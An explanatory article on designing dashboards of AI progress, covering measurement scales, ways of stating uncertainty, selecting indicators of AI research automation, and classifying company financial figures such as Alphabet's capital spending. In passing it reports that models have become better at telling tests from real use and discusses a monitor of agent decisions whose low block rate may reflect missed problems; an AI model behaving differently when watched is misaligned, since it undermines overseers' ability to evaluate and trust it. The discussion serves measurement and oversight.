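# Indicator dashboards for AI progress: which measures to report as numbers and which as directions

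## What a dashboard of AI progress contains

A dashboard of AI progress is a short set of measures that an organisation publishes and updates so that readers can follow how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing. AI here means general-purpose software, such as ChatGPT, that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then write text, answer questions, produce computer code and do many other tasks. A dashboard usually fits on a page or a screen. Each row shows one measure, its latest value, the date of that value and often a small chart of earlier values.

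Each row of a dashboard is an indicator. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who compare countries, defines an indicator as a quantitative or qualitative measure that is based on observed facts and can show the direction of change if taken at regular intervals. An indicator can therefore be a word such as "rising", provided that someone arrives at the word in the same way each time. An indicator also stands in for something else. For example, the number of problems an AI system solves on a particular mathematics test is a countable stand-in for how good AI is at mathematics, which is what most people want to know.

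A good dashboard tracks the same few measures by the same method every month and dates every entry, while a report covers its subject in depth but only once. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, appeared in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. It gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. The best systems scored under 2% when the test came out in 2024. A reader still relying on a 2024 report would have badly underestimated AI's progress, and the 25% figure will go out of date in the same way.

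A forecast estimates a value that does not exist yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reviews predictions of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It cites a large survey of experts whose median date for a related milestone, machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. A survey one year earlier had put the date at 2060. The difference reflects a change in experts' expectations, whereas an indicator should change only when the thing it measures changes.

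Forecasters still need indicators, because they can't check their forecasts without dated values. Sarma and colleagues also want governments to tie changes of plan to observable events, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, which requires someone to monitor for those events. They argue that a yearly assessment will come too late to inform decisions if the most powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s.

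### Capability, computing power and use

Measures of capability show what AI systems can do. The simplest is the share of problems a system solves on a fixed test, or benchmark. Another is the time horizon, used by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task a system can finish. Measures of computing power, or "compute", show what developers have to work with. One example is the electrical power of a data centre, a building full of computers. A report by Bengio and colleagues gives a figure of 1.2 gigawatts for OpenAI's planned Stargate site. Measures of use show how far AI has spread. One example is the number of people who use a leading AI system in a given week, which the same report puts at 700 million or more.

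These groups can diverge for years, so a measure of capability can rise sharply while the matching measure of use stays flat. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI matching human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years of regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors before hospitals adopt it widely.

Economists' terms for such differences in timing go back to a list of indicators that Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns compiled in the 1930s. In the Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, coincident indicators, such as employment and production, describe the current state of the economy. Leading indicators, such as new orders, housing permits and the average working week, tend to turn earlier. Lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, turn later. Many lagging indicators represent costs, and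 when they rise fast late in an expansion, they can warn of growing trouble.

AI progress usually appears first in computing power, then in capability, then in use, and finally in wages and output. A company has to build a data centre before it can train a model there, and the model has to exist before anyone can use it. Whether an indicator is leading therefore depends on what it is compared with, so the number of users lags capability but leads any effect on jobs. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI systems speed up AI research to be the most relevant leading indicator of a sudden acceleration in capability. AI companies are best placed to track this, but competition gives them reasons to keep it private.

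How much weight to give early signals is a matter of judgement. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of economic dashboards, its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warned against relying on "anecdotes or lagging indicators". Yet for one of these dashboards, the Transformation Tracker described in *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), the lab chose direct measures of economic impact over leading, more speculative ones. Both positions are reasonable. The Conference Board could check its leading series against half a century of American booms and recessions. AI has no comparable record of repeated cycles, so calling an AI measure "leading" is a hypothesis about cause and effect, and a dashboard should present it as one.

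### Which arithmetic a measure allows

If a dashboard shows a score of 60 last year and 90 now, many readers will conclude that AI has become 50% better. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on the kind of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) provides the usual classification. It defines measurement as assigning numerals to things by a rule, and different rules support different conclusions. Which conclusions a scale supports depends on how all its numbers could be changed without losing any of the information they record.

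Places in a race form an ordinal scale. Relabelling first, second and third as 1, 5 and 40 would lose no information, because places don't show the gaps between runners. The winner may have finished a second ahead or an hour ahead. A reader can use places to rank the runners and find the middle finisher, but can't subtract them to get differences in time. Ratings of low, medium and high risk are also ordinal.

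Celsius temperature is an interval scale, which means that differences between its values can be compared. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios are not meaningful, because the zero is a convention. Twenty is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. One may replace every value *x* on an interval scale with *ax* + *b* (where *a* is positive), which preserves comparisons of differences but generally not ratios. One may also subtract and average values, but "twice as warm" and "20% warmer" have no meaning. Chess-style ratings, which some organisations use to compare AI models, are also interval scales.

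Kilograms form a ratio scale because zero kilograms means no weight. A 20-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram one, whether measured in kilograms or pounds. The only permitted change is from *x* to *ax*, so ratios and percentages remain valid, along with all other comparisons. Dollars, watts and numbers of users also form ratio scales. Under Stevens's quick test, a scale is not a ratio scale if it would still serve its purpose after a constant was added to every value.

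*Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) recounts a long dispute among statisticians over how strictly these rules apply. Stevens himself granted that averaging ordinal data often leads to useful results. Even so, 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C. One of the statisticians' objections matters for AI. Percentages fit the scheme badly because they have a ceiling as well as a floor, and most benchmark scores are percentages. When a system's score rises from 45% to 90%, it is correct to say that it solves twice as many problems, but the score cannot double again. The increase also does not mean the system is twice as capable, since the newly solved problems may be much harder than the earlier ones or hardly harder at all.

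### The forms an entry can take

The scale limits what readers may do with a value, and a dashboard should state that value only as exactly as the evidence allows. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) collects real examples of nine ways to express uncertainty, from a full probability distribution to a flat denial that any exists. India's 2014 count of wild tigers is near the precise end, with an estimate of 2,226 and a range of 1,945 to 2,491. A dashboard can use a shorter list. As an invented example, an indicator might count how many of a country's 1,000 hospitals have doctors who use AI to write up patient notes.

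| Form | The entry | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 412 | Every hospital must report its use to a public register |
| Rounded number with a range | About 400 (350 to 450) | A survey of a random sample of hospitals |
| Lower bound | At least 300 | Two suppliers publish customer lists; the others do not |
| Order of magnitude | Hundreds | Rough sales figures, with no count of hospitals |
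| Category | "Common", set in advance as 250 to 500 hospitals | Several weak sources that all point to the same band |
| Arrow | Rising | The same 60 hospitals answer each quarter, and more say yes each time, but nobody chose them at random |
| "Not measurable at present" | Those words | No source that anyone could repeat |

The list runs roughly from more precise to less, but a lower bound and an arrow give different information. The lower bound "at least 300" can stay the same for a year while the true number doubles, because it changes only when a supplier publishes a new list. An arrow would show the rise, but not whether it was 5% or 100%. Lower bounds also need careful labels. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly, and in another that almost a billion use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. These statements are compatible,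 but a reader who took the first for a best estimate would think they conflicted.

Sources can disagree even about the direction of a measure, so reporting a direction instead of a number can still mislead. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* brings together surveys of how many people use generative AI for work. One research team found a decrease, while Gallup and another team found continued increases towards 50%. A dashboard should mark this measure "surveys disagree".

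Categories can also mislead when readers cannot tell what is being graded. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same class, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence equally strong for both. The class does not show how much cancer each one causes, and van der Bles and colleagues describe considerable public confusion as a result. A row marked "strong" on an AI dashboard could confuse readers in the same way unless the label makes clear whether the effect is strong or only the evidence for it.

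A row marked "Not measurable at present" is useful because readers may otherwise assume that a question missing from the dashboard does not matter.

### Readers, and two ways to mislead them

Forecasters use a dashboard to test their predictions, AI developers use it to compare their systems with others and see what rivals are building, and the public uses it to judge whether the week's AI news is significant. Policymakers are in the most awkward position because they face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly but evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues consider it important to reduce this uncertainty by monitoring concrete indicators, including tests on real-world tasks and the rate at which developers find better methods.

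The tools for measuring AI progress are poor. A system that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software, and systems can use shortcuts to reach the right answers on multiple-choice tests. In one study, language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and companies don't disclose much of what they know about their own systems.

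A dashboard can mislead through false precision, printing a figure more exact than the data support. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the efficiency of AI methods, or how much less computing power a given level of performance needs as methods improve. Studies of language models suggest a gain of about 3 times a year, but their results are consistent with anything from 2 to 6 times. Over two years, the central estimate compounds to a factor of 9, and the range widens to between 4 and 36. A row that shows only "3x a year" omits this range, which a planner would need to know.

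"About 3x a year (2x to 6x)" is a better entry than either a single figure or "improving", which fits a factor of 4 and a factor of 36 equally well. Vagueness is the harder error to notice because it looks like caution, and it can hide a real change for a long time. In a country with 1,000 hospitals, the entry "hundreds" would stay correct while the number using AI for patient notes rose from 150 to 900.

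## Choosing the indicators

The first step in choosing indicators is to write down the question the dashboard should answer and, if possible, the decision that depends on the answer. "How fast is AI progressing?" is too vague, because almost any number is slightly relevant to it. A more usable question is whether AI has begun to speed up AI research substantially. A government office might need the answer to decide each year whether AI companies must report how much they use AI in their own research. If AI is substantially speeding up research, companies could use each model to build the next one sooner, and the people who check the work would have less time to do it.

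The second step is to write down what the office would observe if the answer were yes and what it would observe if it were no. Some popular measures fail here because they would look much the same either way. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That could happen because AI had made research much faster, but also because AI writes longer code or because coding was never what held researchers up. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure implies if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In every model Kwa tried, a researcher's total output more than doubled. This is a much weaker claim than an eightfold increase, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree even with that.

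A rough calculation helps compare candidate indicators. Suppose the office starts at 50% for yes, and guesses that an eightfold rise in code is 90% likely if the answer is yes and 60% likely if it is no. Seeing the rise multiplies the odds of yes by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the office's estimate only to 60%. An observation that is 60% likely under yes and 10% likely under no multiplies the odds by 6 and raises the estimate to about 86%. The second observation may never occur, but it would be much stronger evidence if it did.

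### Scoring the candidates

The third step is to list candidate indicators freely, and the fourth is to score each as good, fair or poor on five criteria: validity, timeliness, cost, resistance to manipulation, and room before saturation. Because the scores are ordinal, the office should use them to identify any candidate with a fatal weakness, and should not weight them or add them up.

Validity is how closely a measure follows the thing it stands for. RE-Bench, a test of seven machine learning problems, is meant to track the automation of AI research. But Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, notes that the tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A high score on RE-Bench therefore doesn't show that AI can do real AI research.

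Timeliness is how soon a change shows up in the number. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics but concede that many of them lag, so there may be little time left to respond once they look alarming. Timeliness often conflicts with validity, as it did when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose the measures for its tracker. Cost also matters. Few dashboard teams can afford an experiment that compares researchers working with and without AI, because it requires recruiting skilled people and setting them matching tasks.

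How easily an indicator can be manipulated depends on who produces the number and what they stand to gain. Companies like to advertise high test scores, but Chan and colleagues point out that they might understate how much of their research is done by AI, for fear of government intervention. It also matters who owns the test. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score.

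Room before saturation is how much further a measure can move before it no longer distinguishes between systems. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, close to the 90% of human experts, and many later models scored in the high 80s. Harder tests have had a similar problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from METR's evaluations that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

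Some indicators nearly duplicate each other. Epoch AI reports that scores on FrontierMath and on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, correlate closely with scores on three tests of coding and research. A dashboard with all five might therefore provide little more evidence than a dashboard with one. It is more informative to pair measures that fail in different ways. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI taking part in more high-stakes research decisions while defects in AI-generated work also increase. Either trend alone would be ambiguous, but the two together would be worrying.

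The last step is to decide in advance when to retire each indicator, because people are reluctant to drop a long-running, familiar chart. The rule has to allow for the highest score that is actually achievable. Separate analyses suggest that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software repairs, contain errors, so a rule that requires a score of 100% might never take effect. Sometimes the publisher drops a measure first. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped setting risk levels for persuasion, which made a forecasting question about that level impossible to settle.

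### Lists that others have made

Chan and colleagues started from two things that automated AI research might change, the pace of AI progress and people's ability to oversee it, and then looked for data that would reduce uncertainty about those effects. A workshop and a survey informed their choices. They rate each metric's feasibility and sensitivity from low to high, where sensitivity means how much the metric would reveal about a company's secrets or its employees. They discuss significance in prose instead of grading it, which seems right because how much a metric matters depends on the question.

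One of the paper's metrics is the distribution of compute use: how a company divides its computing power among training models, running experiments, serving customers and running AI for its own staff. If AI does more of the research, the last of these should grow, especially relative to customer use. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power on AI for its own staff and 400 on customers, and a year later uses 300 and 600. Both have grown, but the ratio of staff use to customer use has doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, which the company's growth alone wouldn't explain. Feasibility is moderate to high, since companies track computing power closely to control costs. Sensitivity is high, because rivals could learn from the figures how much computing power a company has and what it is working on. The paper therefore suggests confidential reports to governments. Outsiders can make only coarse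 estimates of the split from spending.

The capital share of research spending is easier to obtain but weaker as evidence. It is the percentage of research and development spending that goes to computing power. A company that spends $6 billion of its $10 billion on computing power has a share of 60%. If it then adds a $4 billion training run, the share rises to 10/14, or 71%, even if AI has not taken over any tasks. Chan and colleagues rate feasibility high and sensitivity moderate, and they list larger training runs as one possible cause of a false signal.

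Scores on tests of research skill are the easiest to get, with high feasibility and low sensitivity, and they give the earliest warning. But existing tests mostly cover software engineering, and Chan and colleagues say that raw scores can show that AI is getting closer to automating research but not how far it still has to go.

Companies tend to hold the most informative data. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, says that access to these data depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases". Even invited outsiders can publish only part of what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

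Anthropic had by then published some measures of its own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, names three:

- how much of AI research and development AI itself performs
- how well people and monitoring systems oversee the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision
- how the company allocates its computing power

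IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the first indicator is measured. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). AI "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It was rated a collaborator or higher in over 90% of the work, and none of the work reached full autonomy. The method has the advantage of being repeatable, but it relies on Claude to grade Claude's contribution to the company that makes it.

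The oversight figures are harder to interpret. A live monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August, but that low figure could result from well-behaved agents or from a monitor that misses problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of research compute and safety work about 6%, both for a single week. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less computing power, so the 6% does not measure its share of the company's effort. Still, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs". Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor all three measures from inside the company.

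Sarma and colleagues built their table of indicators around disputes between forecasters. Tests of novel reasoning bear on whether current methods have a fundamental limit, and the share of AI research that AI automates bears on whether progress will accelerate. Productivity statistics bear on how long economic effects take to follow new abilities, and the cost of the largest training runs, compared with the capabilities they produce, bears on diminishing returns. A fifth row covers abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking. The table's weak part is its column on current status, which places AI well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, even though another chapter reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on the same test in February 2026.

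### Whether crossing a line should trigger a response

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating their indicators as automatic "trip wires", where passing a certain value triggers a response decided beforehand. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated tests that their makers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of specifying thresholds in advance. People also dispute what a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate.

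But if people always argue about a milestone after AI reaches it, that is also a reason to agree on its meaning beforehand. IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI capabilities more widely. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend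 on the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a model could improve a great deal at both without its loss changing.

Yet Sarma and colleagues do want some triggers for reassessing plans, including one for when AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. This is not a contradiction if crossing the line requires people to reassess their plans without committing them to a particular response. But by Anthropic's figures, AI leads 26% of the company's research and at least collaborates in over 90%, so whether Anthropic has crossed the 50% line depends on what "substantially" means.

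METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold did not settle the matter, but it gave METR and Anthropic something definite to disagree about in public. A dashboard can reasonably set triggers for a review if it names the data source, the trigger value and the person who decides whether the indicator has reached it.

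### What forecasters found hard to predict

Another way to judge an indicator is by how often it surprises informed people. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the values of various measures at the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to AI work and expected very rapid progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
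|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Run-rate revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
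| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests but badly on revenue, which was nearly twice their median forecast. Their 40% forecast for FrontierMath was less bold than the starting value suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 24% around the time of the survey. An outdated starting figure partly explains the error on revenue, since the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

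This is a reason to include revenue, or a similar measure, on a dashboard. Planners can use a measure that follows its trend to look ahead, but a well-informed reader learns little from its latest value. A measure that departs from its trend is worth checking often, as long as the departures reflect real changes and not noise in the method. One year of data on seven measures isn't enough to establish whether revenue will follow its trend or depart from it in the long run.

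The survey also shows that a predictable test may do little to settle disagreements about when AI will outperform people. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Some people expect a long wait because they think test scores will rise slowly, while others expect scores to rise fast but doubt that this means much. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between two well-known forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Another year of rising scores won't resolve a disagreement about what the scores mean, so Epoch AI proposes collecting more data on AI's real-world effects.

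### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target, usually because there are easier ways to raise the number than improving what it measures. This happened on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. Sarma and colleagues describe how, in April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversational style. The version it released to the public was substantially different. A dashboard that copied the leaderboard would have shown a rank for a model the public didn't have.

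Milder forms are routine. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise their company's score on SWE-Bench Verified. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare training models for a benchmark to teaching a student to the SAT in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They instead gave AI models their own organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Such a test takes more effort to run than most benchmarks, but it is closer to real work, and nobody at an AI company is employed to raise its score.

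A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target. Moore's law began as an observation about the growing number of components on computer chips, and the industry then adopted it as a goal. Chipmakers could meet the goal only by making better chips, so the measure kept roughly the same meaning. When choosing an indicator, it helps to ask what a company would do to raise the number by next month. The measure is fairly safe if the company would buy more computers, but if it would submit a different model from the one it offers the public, the entry needs to come from someone who tests the public version.

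### Cutting twelve candidates to six

The invented government office wants to know whether AI has begun to speed up AI research substantially, and it can now choose from twelve candidate indicators. In the table, "good" under cost means cheap.

| Candidate | Validity | Timeliness | Cost | Resistance to manipulation | Room | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on software tasks, from an outside evaluator | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Keep |
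| Score on a public coding test | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Cut |
| Score on a public test of research engineering | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | Cut |
| Private test of choosing research ideas | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Keep |
| Share of research tasks that AI leads | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Keep |
| Code merged per employee | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Cut |
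| Computing power for staff AI use, relative to customer use | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Keep |
| Capital share of research spending | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Cut |
| Staff survey on how much AI speeds up their work | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Keep |
| Number of AI researchers employed | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Cut |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Keep |
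| Revenue of leading AI companies | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Cut |

Poor validity alone rules out a candidate, however quickly or cheaply it can be measured. Code merged and capital share can both rise sharply without research getting faster. The number of researchers may stay high or even grow while AI takes over most of their tasks, since the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Revenue is an excellent indicator, but not of research speed. The public coding test is close to saturation and mostly measures software skill, which the time horizon covers better. The research engineering test is the only candidate excluded solely because it nearly duplicates another indicator, which is also the time horizon.

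The remaining six indicators have different weaknesses. Companies would report the share of tasks that AI leads and might skew it, so the office compares it with the use of computing power, which is easier to verify. The staff survey is subjective, but its questions are directly about speed. The private test covers the choice of research ideas, which most existing tests leave out. Data on the computing power needed for a fixed score arrives slowly, and changes in it have several possible causes, but it is the only indicator of the six that tracks progress itself instead of the work or tools that might produce it.

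The office also records when it will drop or review each indicator. It will drop the time horizon when the best system completes nearly all of the evaluator's longest tasks, and the private test when its questions leak. It will review the share of tasks that AI leads when that share reaches 90%, because, as Chan and colleagues explain, AI could take over almost every research task while one human job, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace of progress. Automating that job might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the indicator.

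## Telling reported figures, company guidance and estimates apart

A team looking up a value for an indicator will often find several figures for what looks like the same thing. In mid-November 2026, someone looking up Anthropic's revenue could find $33.2 billion, $67.8 billion and $81 billion. All three were correct. The first was the revenue in the company's accounts for the first nine months of the year. Ehsan (2026) calculated the second, in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, by multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four. The third was Anthropic's own figure for its pace of sales at the end of October, scaled up to a year. If a dashboard labels any of them only as "revenue", some readers will mistake it for one of the others.

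The first thing to check about such a figure is whether the period it covers has ended. If it hasn't, the figure is a forecast or a plan, even in an official document. If it has, the next things to check are who produced the figure and whether anyone else verified it.

### Six classes of figure

| Class | How to recognise it | Who answers for it | How it changes | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
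| Audited or filed figure | A past amount in accounts that a company files with a regulator | The company and the officers who sign; for audited accounts, also the auditor | Through dated amendments and, rarely, restatements | Usually accurate, but late, and its definition may not fit the reader's question |
| Company figure without audit | A past or present amount in a press release or speech, or in a filing but outside the accounts | The company alone | The company states a newer figure, sometimes on a new definition | Towards whatever date or definition flatters the company |
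| Guidance | An amount the company expects for a named future period | The company, which rarely faces penalties for an honest miss | On results days, often every quarter | Depends on the quantity; companies like to beat their revenue guidance, so they set it low |
| Announced plan | A future amount with no firm date, or with wording such as "up to" | Often several partners, none of them for the whole | Irregularly, and a plan can lapse without an announcement | Too high and too early |
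| Outside estimate | An inference by someone else from other data | The estimator, whose reputation is at stake | When new data or a better method arrives | In either direction, and estimators who share an assumption err together |
| Press report from unnamed sources | "People familiar with the matter" | The news outlet | A later story or a filing replaces it | Sources choose what to leak, and definitions get lost on the way |

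The first two classes count as reported figures here. Epoch AI's figures for AI chips and data-centre power are mostly estimates by outsiders.

Filed figures are reliable mainly because a company that misstates them faces lawsuits and penalties. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for them, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear. A company files a Form S-1 before it first sells shares to the public. Some filed figures are also unaudited, so a dashboard should use "filed" and "audited" as separate labels. For example, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) notes that Anthropic's accounts for the nine months to September 2026 are unaudited, which is normal for part-year accounts.

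Each figure needs its own classification because one document can contain several kinds. Anthropic's $81 billion appears in an SEC filing, but Anthropic warns there that nobody has independently verified it, so it is an unaudited company figure. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the quarterly revenue of Google's parent company, $127.58 billion, and its chief executive's statement that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. Only the revenue comes from the company's accounts, and the statement about users does not specify whether they use the app every day or have used it once.

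A press report may contain a figure from any of the other classes. In June 2026, Your AI Reference (2026) repeated a Bloomberg report that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter. The figure was company guidance that reached readers third-hand. The dashboard should record both facts, for instance as "company guidance, via press report".

The best figures on a private company may be in other companies' filings. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026. All came from Anthropic's investors, suppliers and customers, each legally answerable for what it disclosed about its own dealings with Anthropic.

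### Capital spending: Alphabet in 2026

Capital spending is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as land, buildings and computers. Listed companies report it every quarter, which makes it one of the best-documented measures for a dashboard of AI progress. Alphabet is a useful example because its planned spending for 2026 grew so much during the year.

In February 2026 Alphabet told investors that it expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year, about double the $91.4 billion it had spent in 2025. It later raised this guidance, and Eastmoney's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价?* (2026) describes the July increase as sharp. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports spending of $35.7 billion in the first quarter, $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third, which adds up to $132.0 billion by the end of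 September. Rijo puts the remaining spending needed to meet the year's plan at $63 billion to $73 billion, so the plan at the end of October was about $195 billion to $205 billion.

Anyone can make a rough outside estimate for the same year by extending the recent trend. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's quarterly spending rose by an average of $7.8 billion a quarter. One more rise of that size gives $59 billion for the fourth quarter and $191 billion for the year, which is below the company's range. Spending also grew by an average of 22.6% a quarter, and one more rise of that percentage gives $63 billion and $195 billion, the bottom of the range. The data give no reason to prefer either estimate. Wall Street analysts use more elaborate methods, but Eastmoney's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026) reports that Alphabet's third-quarter revenue, adjusted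 earnings per share and free cash flow all fell short of their expectations.

A dashboard could have shown the position at the end of October like this:

| Alphabet capital spending | Amount | Class | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $91.4 billion | Filed | February 2026 |
| January to September 2026 | $132.0 billion | Filed | October 2026 |
| 2026, first guidance | $175–185 billion | Guidance | February 2026 |
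| 2026, current guidance | About $195–205 billion | Guidance, worked out from Rijo's figures | October 2026 |
| 2026, if the recent trend continues | $191–195 billion | Outside estimate | October 2026 |

Alphabet's guidance implies a rise of $12 billion to $22 billion in a single quarter, compared with a largest quarterly rise so far in 2026 of $9.2 billion. The company may well manage it, since it knows which deliveries it expects before the end of December, unlike an outsider extrapolating a trend. If it falls short, the cause might be late deliveries of equipment rather than a change of mind about AI.

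Another company's capital spending total may not match Alphabet's even if both have built the same data centres. Alphabet counts the cash it pays for property and equipment, including offices, land and the computers that run Search and YouTube, as well as everything it buys for AI. Its total leaves out equipment and buildings acquired under finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases in instalments. Microsoft's headline figure includes them. For the quarter that ended in September 2025, Microsoft reported $34.9 billion of capital spending on that basis but only $19.4 billion of cash paid for property and equipment. The smaller figure is the one comparable with Alphabet's, but many published comparisons use the larger one. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its "2026" and Alphabet's overlap by only six months. Amazon's total includes warehouses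 and delivery equipment.

Some spending on AI hardware is not capital spending. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has begun selling complete TPU systems to customers. Equipment that a company makes for sale counts as inventory until somebody buys it. Rijo reports that Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Alphabet doesn't explain the increase, but if much of it is TPU systems, a chart of capital spending misses several billion dollars of AI hardware.

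Commitments are another separate quantity. They are contracts to pay in future, sometimes over decades, and companies often disclose them as a single very large total. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments come to $1.08 trillion and run past 2031. That is more than five times the company's planned capital spending for 2026, and plotting the two on the same line would be a bad mistake.

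AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) breaks down Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments. Anthropic expects to pay only $69.8 billion of this in the 12 months after September 2026, and about $213.8 billion depends on conditions or on cancellable contracts.

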